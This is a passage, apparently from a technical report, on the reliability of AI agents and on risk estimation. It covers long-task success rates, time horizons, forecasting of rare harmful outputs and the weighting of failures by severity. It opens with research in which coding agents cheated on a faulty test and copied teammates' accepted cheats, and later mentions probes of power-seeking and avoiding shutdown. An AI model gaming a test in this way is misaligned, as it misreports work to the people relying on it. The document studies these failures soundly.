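In all the models above, errors coincide because components face the same difficulty. Agents that work together can also copy each other's errors. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on gpt-5.6-luna. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution fails. The rules forbade writing code to fit particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task, so an agent that made the faulty test pass had cheated.

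When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Team, first round, empty record | 33% |
| Team, only honest work in the record | 4% |
| Team, accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer had judged a teammate's cheat | 34% |
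| Network of 256, no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| Network of 256, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

The high rate in the first round came from one sentence in the instructions, which said the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In later experiments, Vaid planted the cheat and changed only what the record showed. With gpt-5.6-luna, a single accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96%. This is stronger evidence of copying than the comparison between neighbours in the networks, where other differences could have contributed.

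An analyst who assumed that agents cheat independently, each at the 7% rate from tests of single agents, would put the chance that at least half of a 16-agent team cheats at about 4 in a million. Measuring the correlation between agents working separately would not correct this estimate, because those agents could not copy each other. Testers need to run the team with its shared record in place.

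Another problem with multiplying *p* by *m* is that an error can make later errors more likely even when a check catches it, as happened with the AI reviewer. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so *m* was 0.6%. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat there went on to cheat themselves, about five times the rate for agents working alone.

The effect varied greatly between models and tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the networks, cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds, but on a second problem none of 3,055 agents cheated. Every task had a test that honest work could not pass, so the percentages do not predict how often teams of agents cheat in ordinary use.

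Warnings from honest agents reduced the spread of cheating, but timing mattered. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not show whether the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 82% if it showed that the system had. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept code only after it has passed hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before acceptance. The experiments do not show whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would also stop the copying.

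## Errors over long tasks and large deployments

An agent that takes hundreds of steps to finish a task has hundreds of chances to make a mistake that spoils it. If a company runs the agent on a million tasks, it may also see very rare failures, including some that never appeared in testing.

### Success over many steps

The simplest model of a long task assumes that each step fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that a single failure spoils the whole task. The agent then completes a task of *n* steps with probability

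$$P(\text{success})=(1-p)^n$$

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes about 37% of 100-step tasks and 0.004% of 1,000-step tasks. To complete 99% of 100-step tasks, it can make only about one error per 10,000 steps.

Whether errors are independent matters far more here than it did for the four outputs of the refund tool. Suppose the agent went wrong at every step of one task in a hundred and made no mistakes in the others. Its error rate per step would still be 1%, but it would complete 99% of its tasks.

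Agents can also notice and repair their errors. If an agent repairs a share *r* of its errors in time, *p* in the formula becomes *p*(1 − *r*). An agent that errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine errors in ten completes about 90% of 100-step tasks, as many as one that makes a tenth of the errors and repairs none. Testers who score each step separately miss these repairs, because they happen in later steps.

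Checkpoints make repair easier. They are saved states the agent can return to if a test shows that the work since then is faulty. The table shows a 100-step task split into ten blocks of ten steps. Each step fails 1% of the time, and every new attempt is independent of the last.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed correctly | Average steps used |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 37% | 100 |
| Up to three attempts at the whole task | 75% | 204 |
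| Up to three attempts at each block | 99% | 110 |
| The same, but the test misses one faulty block in five | 81% | 108 |

The gain depends on the quality of the test and on whether a new attempt is independent of earlier ones. An agent that misunderstood an instruction will probably misunderstand it again, just as repeated votes by one model tend to agree. A checkpoint lets the agent restore an old version of a file but not take back an email or a payment, so the test has to come before those steps.

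Real steps also differ in difficulty, and the average error rate per step doesn't show which steps to improve. Suppose one step of the 100 fails half the time and the other 99 fail 0.5% of the time. The average error rate is still about 1%, and the agent completes 30% of its tasks. Making the 99 easy steps perfect would raise that to 50%, while making the hard step as reliable as the others would raise it to 61%.

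### A half-life for AI agents

Agents divide their work into steps differently, which makes steps hard to compare. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. It runs agents on tasks of many lengths, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to their success rates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The horizon describes the difficulty of the task rather than the agent's working time, since the agent is usually several times faster than the human on tasks it completes.

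*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simple explanation of METR's data. For each minute a human would need for a task, the agent has the same chance of failing, regardless of how much it has already completed. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, calls this chance the hazard rate. If the hazard rate is constant, success falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is a half-life like that of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

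If *T*₅₀ is the half-life, the longest task that the agent completes with probability *q* is

$$T_q=T_{50}\times\frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}$$

| Required success rate | Longest task, as a share of the half-life | With a half-life of 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | About 1/3 | 3 hours 13 minutes |
| 90% | About 1/7 | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 99% | About 1/70 | 9 minutes |
| 99.9% | About 1/700 | 52 seconds |

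Ord took the pattern as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that an agent that fails any one of them fails the task, and that agents at the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents and judged, without a formal test, that they fitted about as well overall as METR's own curves, better for some agents and worse for others, while using one parameter instead of two. A constant hazard predicts that an agent's horizon at 80% success will be 0.32 times its horizon at 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated horizons of 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25. For GPT-5, the horizons were 25 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, so the ratio was 0.18. Humans succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard,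 their success rate would fall to about 0.4% at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives, but they completed more than 20% of tasks of that length.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis after a reanalysis of METR's data with a Weibull curve:

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

*S(t)* is the probability of completing a task of length *t*, and *s* sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if the shape *κ* is 1, falls over time if *κ* is smaller, and rises if it is larger. The estimates of *κ* were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

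The choice of curve makes a large difference at high success rates. The three curves in the next table all pass through GPT-5's 50% horizon. Two of them, the Weibull curve and the log-logistic curve that METR uses, also pass through its 80% horizon.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on an 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 44 minutes | 2 minutes | 9% |
| Weibull | 25 minutes | 14 seconds | 20% |
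| Log-logistic | 25 minutes | 29 seconds | 26% |

Assuming a constant hazard overestimates the 80% horizon by less than a factor of two, so the one-third rule is a usable rough guide. The one-seventieth rule is much less reliable. Ord reports that, of the two flexible curves, the log-logistic gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull does, and the data do not show which is right. METR publishes no 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If one task in a hundred is impossible because of a mistake in its set-up, even a perfect agent can't score above 99%.

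### Does an agent become more reliable as it works?

The hazard measured across many tasks can fall over time even when it is constant within each task. This happens, for example, if half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with an error rate of 0.1% per step, and the other half are hard, with a rate of 1.9%. A falling hazard therefore does not necessarily mean that surviving the first hour of a task makes an agent less likely to fail in the second.

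| Length of task | Easy tasks completed | Hard tasks completed | All tasks completed | Completion rate compared with tasks 100 steps shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 90% | 15% | 53% | 53% |
| 200 steps | 82% | 2% | 42% | 80% |
| 300 steps | 74% | 0.3% | 37% | 89% |

In the last column, the agent appears to become more reliable as it goes on, but only because it has already failed most of the hard tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a hazard that rises within every task is consistent with every log-logistic or Weibull curve of success against task length, however precisely METR measures the curve.

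In METR's results, GPT-5's success rate varied widely among tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An agent given the same two-hour job every day may therefore well succeed almost every day or almost never, rather than on half the days.

Zhao uses repeated runs of the same task to avoid the problem. With a constant hazard, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, and so does requiring two independent runs to succeed. The chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should then equal the chance of completing a two-hour task. If the hazard falls during a task, the single task with the same chance of success is longer than two hours, and if the hazard rises, it is shorter.

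For the leading models in METR's public data, the matching task was typically only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long, which points to a rising hazard. No model's 95% interval clearly indicated a falling hazard in any of the main analyses. For all five leading models in METR's older data release, runs from different batches gave intervals entirely on the rising side. In the newer release, the result depended on where the human times came from. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise.

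These results rest on assumptions that can't be verified from the data. Runs of the same task must fail independently, and the mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length. METR also never observes one task at several lengths, so the apparent rise could mean that tasks become harder for AI faster than they become longer for people. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Drew Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly changed across tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, but rose steadily with length outside that range. An agent therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

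The horizons have also outgrown the tasks that METR first used to measure them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) corrected its curve-fitting, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the estimated speed of progress changed by less than 10%.

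METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The updated set includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 99% horizon is 35 minutes under a constant hazard and 2 minutes under a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6. A company that needs 99% reliability would learn more by testing the agent on the company's own short tasks than by extrapolating from either curve.

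### From one task to a million queries

METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because people could work on them separately. A deployment differs from a long task for the same reason. If the refund tool misjudges one claim, it can still get the next one right, so the company mainly needs to know how many claims go wrong. If even one failure of a certain kind would be unacceptable, the company needs to know the probability of at least one, and the formula for a long task applies again.

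A language model's answer to a query can vary from one attempt to the next. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore give each query *x* an *elicitation probability* *p(x)*, the chance that an output sampled for that query shows some unwanted behaviour. A query that the model seems to refuse may still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. They define three measures of risk for a deployment of *n* queries:

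- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the *n* queries.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- *Aggregate risk* is the probability that at least one output shows the behaviour when the model answers each query once:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-p(x_i)\bigr)$$

If users send independent queries from the same distribution and the model answers each once, aggregate risk depends only on the mean elicitation probability *μ*. Before anyone knows which queries will arrive, each has the same chance *μ* of producing the behaviour, so the probability of at least one failure is

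$$1-(1-\mu)^n$$

Whether the risk is spread evenly over all queries or concentrated in a few matters only in testing and when people repeat a query. The table compares two models with the same mean risk of 1 in 100,000.

| | Every query fails 1 time in 100,000 | 1 query in 100,000 always fails, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment: a million independent queries, one answer each | 10 failures expected | 10 failures expected |
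| Test: 1,000 queries, 1,000 answers each | 10 failures expected | 99% chance of no failures, 1% chance of at least 1,000 |
| A user sends the riskiest query 10,000 times | 0.1 failures expected | 10,000 failures |

The test produces a million answers in both cases, but for the second model it will probably miss the only queries that matter. More answers to the same 1,000 queries would not help. If a company puts randomly chosen queries into templates and sends each a thousand times, the expected number of failures stays the same, but the failures come in clusters. If people repeat or share a query because it works, as they do with jailbreaks, the expected number rises.

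### Extrapolating the highest probabilities

Jones and colleagues use the riskiest queries in a small test to forecast the risky queries it missed. They rely on extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually high or low values. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution comes to resemble one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution.

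1. **Measure.** Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test query.
2. **Convert.** Turn each probability into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. A higher probability gives a higher score.
3. **Fit a line.** Let *S(ψ)* be the share of queries that score above *ψ*. In a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of this share falls along a nearly straight line, log *S(ψ)* = *aψ* + *b*, where *a* is negative. The ten highest scores in the test determine *a* and *b*.
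4. **Extend the line.** Let *Q(n)* be the score that one query in *n* exceeds. Its share is 1/*n*, so

$$-\log n=a\,Q(n)+b \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}$$

The paper has the first of these equations right but then prints log *n* − *b* in the solution, which is a slip. Converting the score back into a probability gives

$$p_n=e^{-e^{-Q(n)}},\qquad -\log p_n=e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}$$

Each tenfold increase in *n* therefore multiplies −log *p_n* by the same factor, which is less than 1. For example, suppose that in the test one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, so the forecast multiplies it by two thirds for each further tenfold increase in *n*. The last column assumes that the line holds for all queries.

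| Number of queries *n* | Exponent | Forecast for the riskiest query | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% | 74% |

With the misprinted sign, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be more than 99% instead of 1.7%.

The mean elicitation probability in this example is about 1.3 in a million. About 63% of it comes from the riskiest 0.01% of queries, and a test of 1,000 queries has about a 10% chance of including any of them. A simple average over the test queries would therefore usually underestimate the mean.

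### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each. The researchers used small samples of these queries to forecast the results for much larger samples, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. The models they tested date from 2024.

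Of the misuse forecasts that used only 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% fell within a factor of ten of the true value. For forecasts of worst-query risk across all the sample sizes tested, the figure was 72%. The baseline for comparison was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so depends mostly on ordinary queries.

| | Gumbel tail | Log-normal baseline |
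|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, typical error | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Worst-query risk, share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Behaviour frequency from 1,000 queries, typical error | Factor of 6 | Factor of 11,000 |
| Aggregate risk from 1,000 queries, typical error | Factor of 20 | Factor of 300 |

The typical errors are averages on a logarithmic scale. An error of a factor of 50 can be small in absolute terms when the probability is tiny, as many of these were, and the average error in worst-query risk was less than two percentage points. For a safety decision, the share of forecasts that are too low matters more, because those forecasts make a model look safer than it is. The Gumbel method overestimates risk more often, but a third of its forecasts were still too low.

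Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. A developer can calculate this from the model's word probabilities with little compute and without sampling any answers, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. They also predicted correctly in 75% of cases whether the riskiest query would elicit the keyword more than half the time. A hundred answers are too few to measure a probability much below 1%, so rarer behaviours require far more sampling.

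The method also worked for queries not designed as attacks. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was, for example, to seek power or avoid shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing such an option were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. The researchers acknowledge that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does as an agent.

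All of these forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The method corrects for the size of a test but not for an unrepresentative mix of queries. It also can't forecast failures on a kind of risky query that the test did not include. In the earlier example of a model that always fails on one query in 100,000, the ten highest scores in a test of 1,000 would almost certainly come from harmless queries, and the line through them would not predict the failure.

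The experiments extrapolated by at most about three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use requires six. Attackers also change the distribution of queries when they adapt their wording to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues suggest measuring elicitation probabilities on real queries during deployment and updating the forecast as new queries arrive. A developer could then notice some of these changes before the behaviour occurs.

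## Weighting failures by severity

A forecast of how often a model fails counts a refund that is slightly too high and a leaked bank account number as one failure each. To get from failures to risk, an analyst sorts them into types and multiplies the rate of each type by the harm it does:

$$H=\sum_j \lambda_j s_j$$

*H* is the expected harm per use, *λ_j* is the rate of failures of type *j*, and *s_j* is the average harm from one such failure, counting harmless failures as zero. The table uses invented figures to compare two models for the refund tool over 10,000 claims.

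| Type of failure | Harm per failure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund slightly too high | $10 | 200 | 50 |
| Refund that nobody owes | $80 | 20 | 20 |
| Bank details sent to another customer | $5,000 | 0 | 1 |
| **All failures** | | **220** | **71** |
| **Expected harm** | | **$3,600** | **$7,100** |

Model B fails a third as often as model A but does twice as much harm. Most of that harm comes from the leak, which a test of 1,000 claims would probably miss. Severity weighting therefore makes the result depend on the failures that tests measure least reliably.

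Most safety benchmarks do not weight failures by severity. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues surveyed, 166 (79%) report the share of outputs that pass or fail as their main or only result. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those justify their scale, for instance with earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 rely on their authors' judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason.

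### Severity scores in ERRORQUAKE

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) uses a method from earthquake research to study how severe models' errors are. A language model wrote 10,000 factual questions in eight fields, including law and finance. Wang asked 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to answer them. Two other language models scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4, in half-point steps. A wrong middle name scores 1, the wrong year for a major event 2, and an invented court case 4.

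Seismologists describe how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they get stronger with a slope *b*, and Wang fits the same line to errors:

$$\log_{10}N(m)=a-bm$$

*N(m)* is the number of errors with a severity of at least *m*. If *b* is 1, errors of severity 3 or more are a tenth as common as errors of severity 2 or more. If *b* is smaller, the distribution has a heavier tail, so severe errors make up a larger share of all errors.

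Wang calls the severity distributions of 17 of the 21 models heavy-tailed because some curve other than an exponential fits them best. This test is weak because a distribution that departs from an exponential can have a lighter tail as well as a heavier one. The severity scale also ends at 4, so no single error can outweigh thousands of others the way one court award might.

In the main result, which uses the model judges' scores, 31 of the 210 possible pairs of models have error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different slopes. With what Wang calls human-consensus scores, the count is 85. Wang describes how three people rated 519 answers, but not how human scores were collected for the 186,521 answers behind the count of 85, so 31 is the safer figure.

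But different slopes don't necessarily mean different risks. The first two models in the next table are Wang's leading example of a matched pair. The counts come from the model judges' scores on about 4,000 of the questions.

| Model | Error rate | Slope *b* | Severity 2.5 or more, per million answers | Severity 3 or more, per million answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.7% | 0.655 | 11,000 | 4,260 |
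| Ministral-14B | 58.6% | 1.122 | 18,300 | 4,260 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 59.2% | 1.052 | 10,800 | 3,250 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.7% | 0.979 | 101,700 | 62,700 |

Wang reports a much heavier tail for DeepSeek-V3.2 than for Ministral-14B, yet the two models make the same number of errors of severity 3 or more, and Ministral makes more of severity 2.5 or more. Their slopes are hard to compare because Wang's method sets the minimum severity for the fit separately for each model. On the full set of questions, it fits DeepSeek's slope to all errors but Ministral's only to those of severity 2.5 or more. Fitted to all its errors, Ministral's slope is 0.534, which would give it the heavier tail. Wang also reports that models with matching error rates differ tenfold in errors of severity 3 or more, but the largest such difference in the paper's table is about 3.5-fold.

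The comparison between Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-Next-80B is better evidence for weighting errors by severity than the slopes are. Gemma makes a third fewer errors but 19 times as many severe ones. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, since the second judge often failed to return a score for small models' answers. On all 10,000 questions the gap is smaller, but Gemma still makes fewer errors than Qwen and more that reach severity 3 (371, compared with at most 106).

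The kind of error also changes with severity. The three human raters classed 71% of errors scored 0.5 to 1 as failures to recall a fact correctly and none as fabrications. They classed 14% of errors scored 2 to 4 as recall failures and 39% as fabrications. The difference is partly due to the scale, which reserves its top two scores for fabrication.

### How far to trust the judges

Wang's model judges agreed only moderately. The average of two judges had a reliability of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.85 for the average of the three people. The judges were also too harsh. One person checked 340 answers with a score of 2 and found that a third of them deserved 0 or 0.5. In a pilot with 100 answers, the judges flagged every answer that a human scored at 2.5 or more, but only 18% of the answers they flagged had a human score that high. The counts per million are therefore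 probably several times too high.

The share of overly harsh scores ranged from 15% to 55% between models, based on 20 answers each. This casts doubt on Wang's argument that the models can still be compared, which requires the judges to be about equally harsh on every model. The slopes from the judges' scores did rank 15 models much as the human scores did (a correlation of 0.89), although with only about 35 human-rated answers per model. The ranking also depends on the scale. When Wang merged the nine scores into five, the new ranking correlated only weakly with the old one (0.16).

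### Why severity scores resist arithmetic

The weighted sum needs severities in a unit such as dollars or injuries, but most scales only rank failures from less to more severe. The scores in ERRORQUAKE are of this kind, as are the 0-to-10 scores that a model judge gives agents' errors in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). A 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), on radiation treatment, concludes that statements such as "twice the risk" have no formal validity on such scales and that averaging several raters' scores is not justified.

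Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, uses two fuel leaks to show what can go wrong. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. An American military standard puts both in the highest frequency class and the larger spill in a higher severity class, so the weekly leak gets the higher risk rating. But the one-ounce leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much. Multiplying class numbers doesn't solve the problem, because two scenarios with the same product can differ in actual risk by a factor of almost a thousand (*Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*, 2016).

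Analysts can replace the scores with weights, but the result may then depend on which weights they choose. Researchers who evaluate machine translation often count a minor error as 1, a major one as 5 and a critical one as 25, as in *LQM* (2026). Suppose one model makes 40 minor, 6 major and 1 critical error, and another makes 20, 8 and 3. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the totals are 55 and 45, so the second model looks better. With weights of 1, 5 and 25, the totals are 95 and 135, so the first looks better.

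Even people who use the same severity scale often disagree with each other and with their own earlier ratings. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023), 59 users of CVSS, a common severity score for software vulnerabilities, rated some vulnerabilities a second time, and 68% gave different severity ratings.

The same error can also do very different amounts of harm. A wrong date may cost a student one mark in an essay, but it may cost a client the whole case if a lawyer relies on it for a filing deadline. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a study of translation quality, dropped the "critical" category because its definition often depends on context. For a system used in several contexts, each combination of context *i* and failure type *j* needs its own severity:

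$$H=\sum_i p_i\sum_j \lambda_{ij}\,s_{ij}$$

Here *p_i* is again the context's share of use. A model's developer may be able to measure the failure rates, but usually only the company that deploys the model can estimate the severities.

When harm has no natural unit, experts can still choose the weights deliberately. For Yu and colleagues' benchmark on teenagers' mental health, experts converted four levels of need, 0 to 3, into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so the step from level 2 to level 3 counts six times as much as the step from 0 to 1. A language model graded how far each response fell short, not just whether it did. In the suicide-attempt scenarios, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 had equal failure rates, but the published totals imply that potential harm per conversation was about 1.5 times as high for claude-sonnet-5. A difference of this size is uncertain because the grading model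 matched an expert's judgement on only 77% of 30 sampled responses.

### Potential harm in medical advice

Medicine has established definitions of harm, which makes grading somewhat easier. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 100 cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variants with irrelevant details changed. They listed actions a doctor might take in each case, 4,249 in all, and three physicians rated every action from 1 (clearly inappropriate) to 9 (clearly appropriate). Recommending an action rated 1 or omitting one rated 9 counts as a severe error. The harm is moderate if the rating is 2 or 8, and mild if it is 3 or 7.

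Across 20 language models and four clinical AI tools, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error. Omissions made up more than 80% of these errors, so a benchmark that only counts false statements would miss most of them. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. To know whether a tool reduces risk, a hospital has to compare it with the care patients would otherwise get.

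Wu and colleagues report that the physicians agreed on 95.5% of the clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions. But they counted ratings of 7 (mild harm), 8 (moderate harm) and 9 (severe harm) as agreeing with each other. To compensate, they treated an error as severe only if all three physicians did. A language model matched the answers to the list of actions and agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, but it often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it.

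The study calculates an overall score by weighting mild, moderate and severe errors at 1, 8 and 24. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because small changes to them hardly altered the ranking of models. That is a sensible way to choose weights for a leaderboard, but it doesn't show that a severe error does 24 times as much harm as a mild one. The score therefore can't serve as *H* in the weighted sum. Wu and colleagues also caution against reading their harm rates as rates of real clinical events.

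Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, compared a plain error rate with one graded by severity. They asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which mentioned something that does not exist. Of the 500 answers, 89.8% contained unsupported content, most often a citation the researchers could not verify, but only 13.0% contained an error that could change a patient's treatment. Counting only those errors shrank the gap between the best and worst models from 27 percentage points to 6, too little to separate any two models reliably. Allaf and Ozcan set their own threshold for severity, but under the other definitions they tried, the plain rate was still between 2.1 and 7.9 times the graded one.

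### Three rules, three choices

A company that measures severity in dollars still has to decide how to combine it with frequency. Suppose the company can choose among three refund systems, all of which make small errors that cost 50 dollars each and large errors that cost 20,000 dollars each. Per 10,000 claims, it accepts at most 1,000 small errors, the most its staff can correct, and at most one large error.

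| Per 10,000 claims | System X | System Y | System Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small errors | 100 | 600 | 1,500 |
| Large errors | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected loss per claim | **$4.50** | $5.00 | $7.50 |
| Within both limits | No | **Yes** | No |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of claims | $449 | $250 | **$50** |

Each rule selects a different system. Expected loss suits a company with millions of claims, because its average loss per claim will be close to the expected loss. A small shop that could not survive a loss of 20,000 dollars has good reason to choose Z, even though it costs 3 dollars more per claim than X.

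The last row of the table is the *expected shortfall*, also called conditional value at risk. The better-known *value at risk* is the loss that a given share of cases does not exceed. At 99%, it is 50 dollars for all three systems, since large errors affect far fewer than 1% of claims. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) notes the criticism that value at risk ignores the severity of losses in the far tail. Expected shortfall includes these losses, but Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, point out that its definition needs care when many outcomes have the same value. Averaging every loss of at least 50 dollars would give 83 dollars for system Y instead of 250, because this includes all 601 errors, or 6% of claims. Expected shortfall also depends on the chosen share of cases. For the worst 0.01% of claims, it is 20,000 dollars for both X and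 Y.

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) applied expected shortfall to language models. Three model judges scored the answers of 11 models to 901 socially sensitive prompts, and the paper compared each model's average score with its average over the worst 5% of its answers. The two averages rank only one of the 55 pairs of models differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly better overall average than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 versus 0.463, where lower is better) but a worse average over its worst 5% (3.78 versus 3.50). *SHARP* treats its scores as giving only an order, which makes both averages hard to interpret.

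Choosing between measures is sometimes unnecessary. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) compares whole distributions using *second-order stochastic dominance*. One system dominates another if its average loss over the worst cases is no higher, whatever share of cases is included. Anyone who dislikes risk can then safely prefer the dominant system. None of the three refund systems dominates another.

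Separate limits for each class of severity are common where accidents can kill, including in automated driving. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives the general form for the probability of an accident with more than *n* deaths:

$$P(N>n)\le \frac{C}{n^{\alpha}}$$

*C* sets the overall strictness. Accidents with ten times as many deaths have to be ten times as rare if *α* is 1, and a hundred times as rare if *α* is 2. The higher value reflects the public's aversion to disasters.

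Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that such limits are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. In the refund example, the limits exclude system X for one large error too many, however few small ones it makes. Evans and Verlander would instead minimise expected disutility, a sum that weights each outcome by how bad it is for those affected. The weights can reflect an aversion to large losses. If the company counts each large error at twice its dollar cost, system Y has the lowest total, and at three times, system Z does. The company then has to state how much worse it considers a large loss, which a limit of one large error does not require.

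## Setting a failure budget and dividing it among operating conditions

A company can decide for itself to allow one large refund error in 10,000 claims, because it bears the loss. A carmaker puts other people in danger, so regulators and the public have a say in how many injuries are tolerable. Engineers then divide that total among the conditions in which the car drives and the components that could fail, and each share is called a failure budget.

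### Where the total comes from

Many limits for automated driving are based on human driving. BMW's framework requires a "positive risk balance", meaning fewer injuries with the system switched on than with a human driving. In an illustrative example, Werling and colleagues assume that manual driving in comparable conditions leads to 140 severe and 10 fatal injuries in 10⁹ hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour combined. The system's rate must be below this by a safety factor. The system must also cause fewer deaths, and fewer injuries overall, than human drivers.

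The result depends on which human drivers one chooses for comparison. Accident statistics include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) points out that UN and EU rules set a higher standard, treating a risk as unreasonable if it exceeds that of a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Accident statistics don't single out such drivers, so a manufacturer has to estimate how often they crash.

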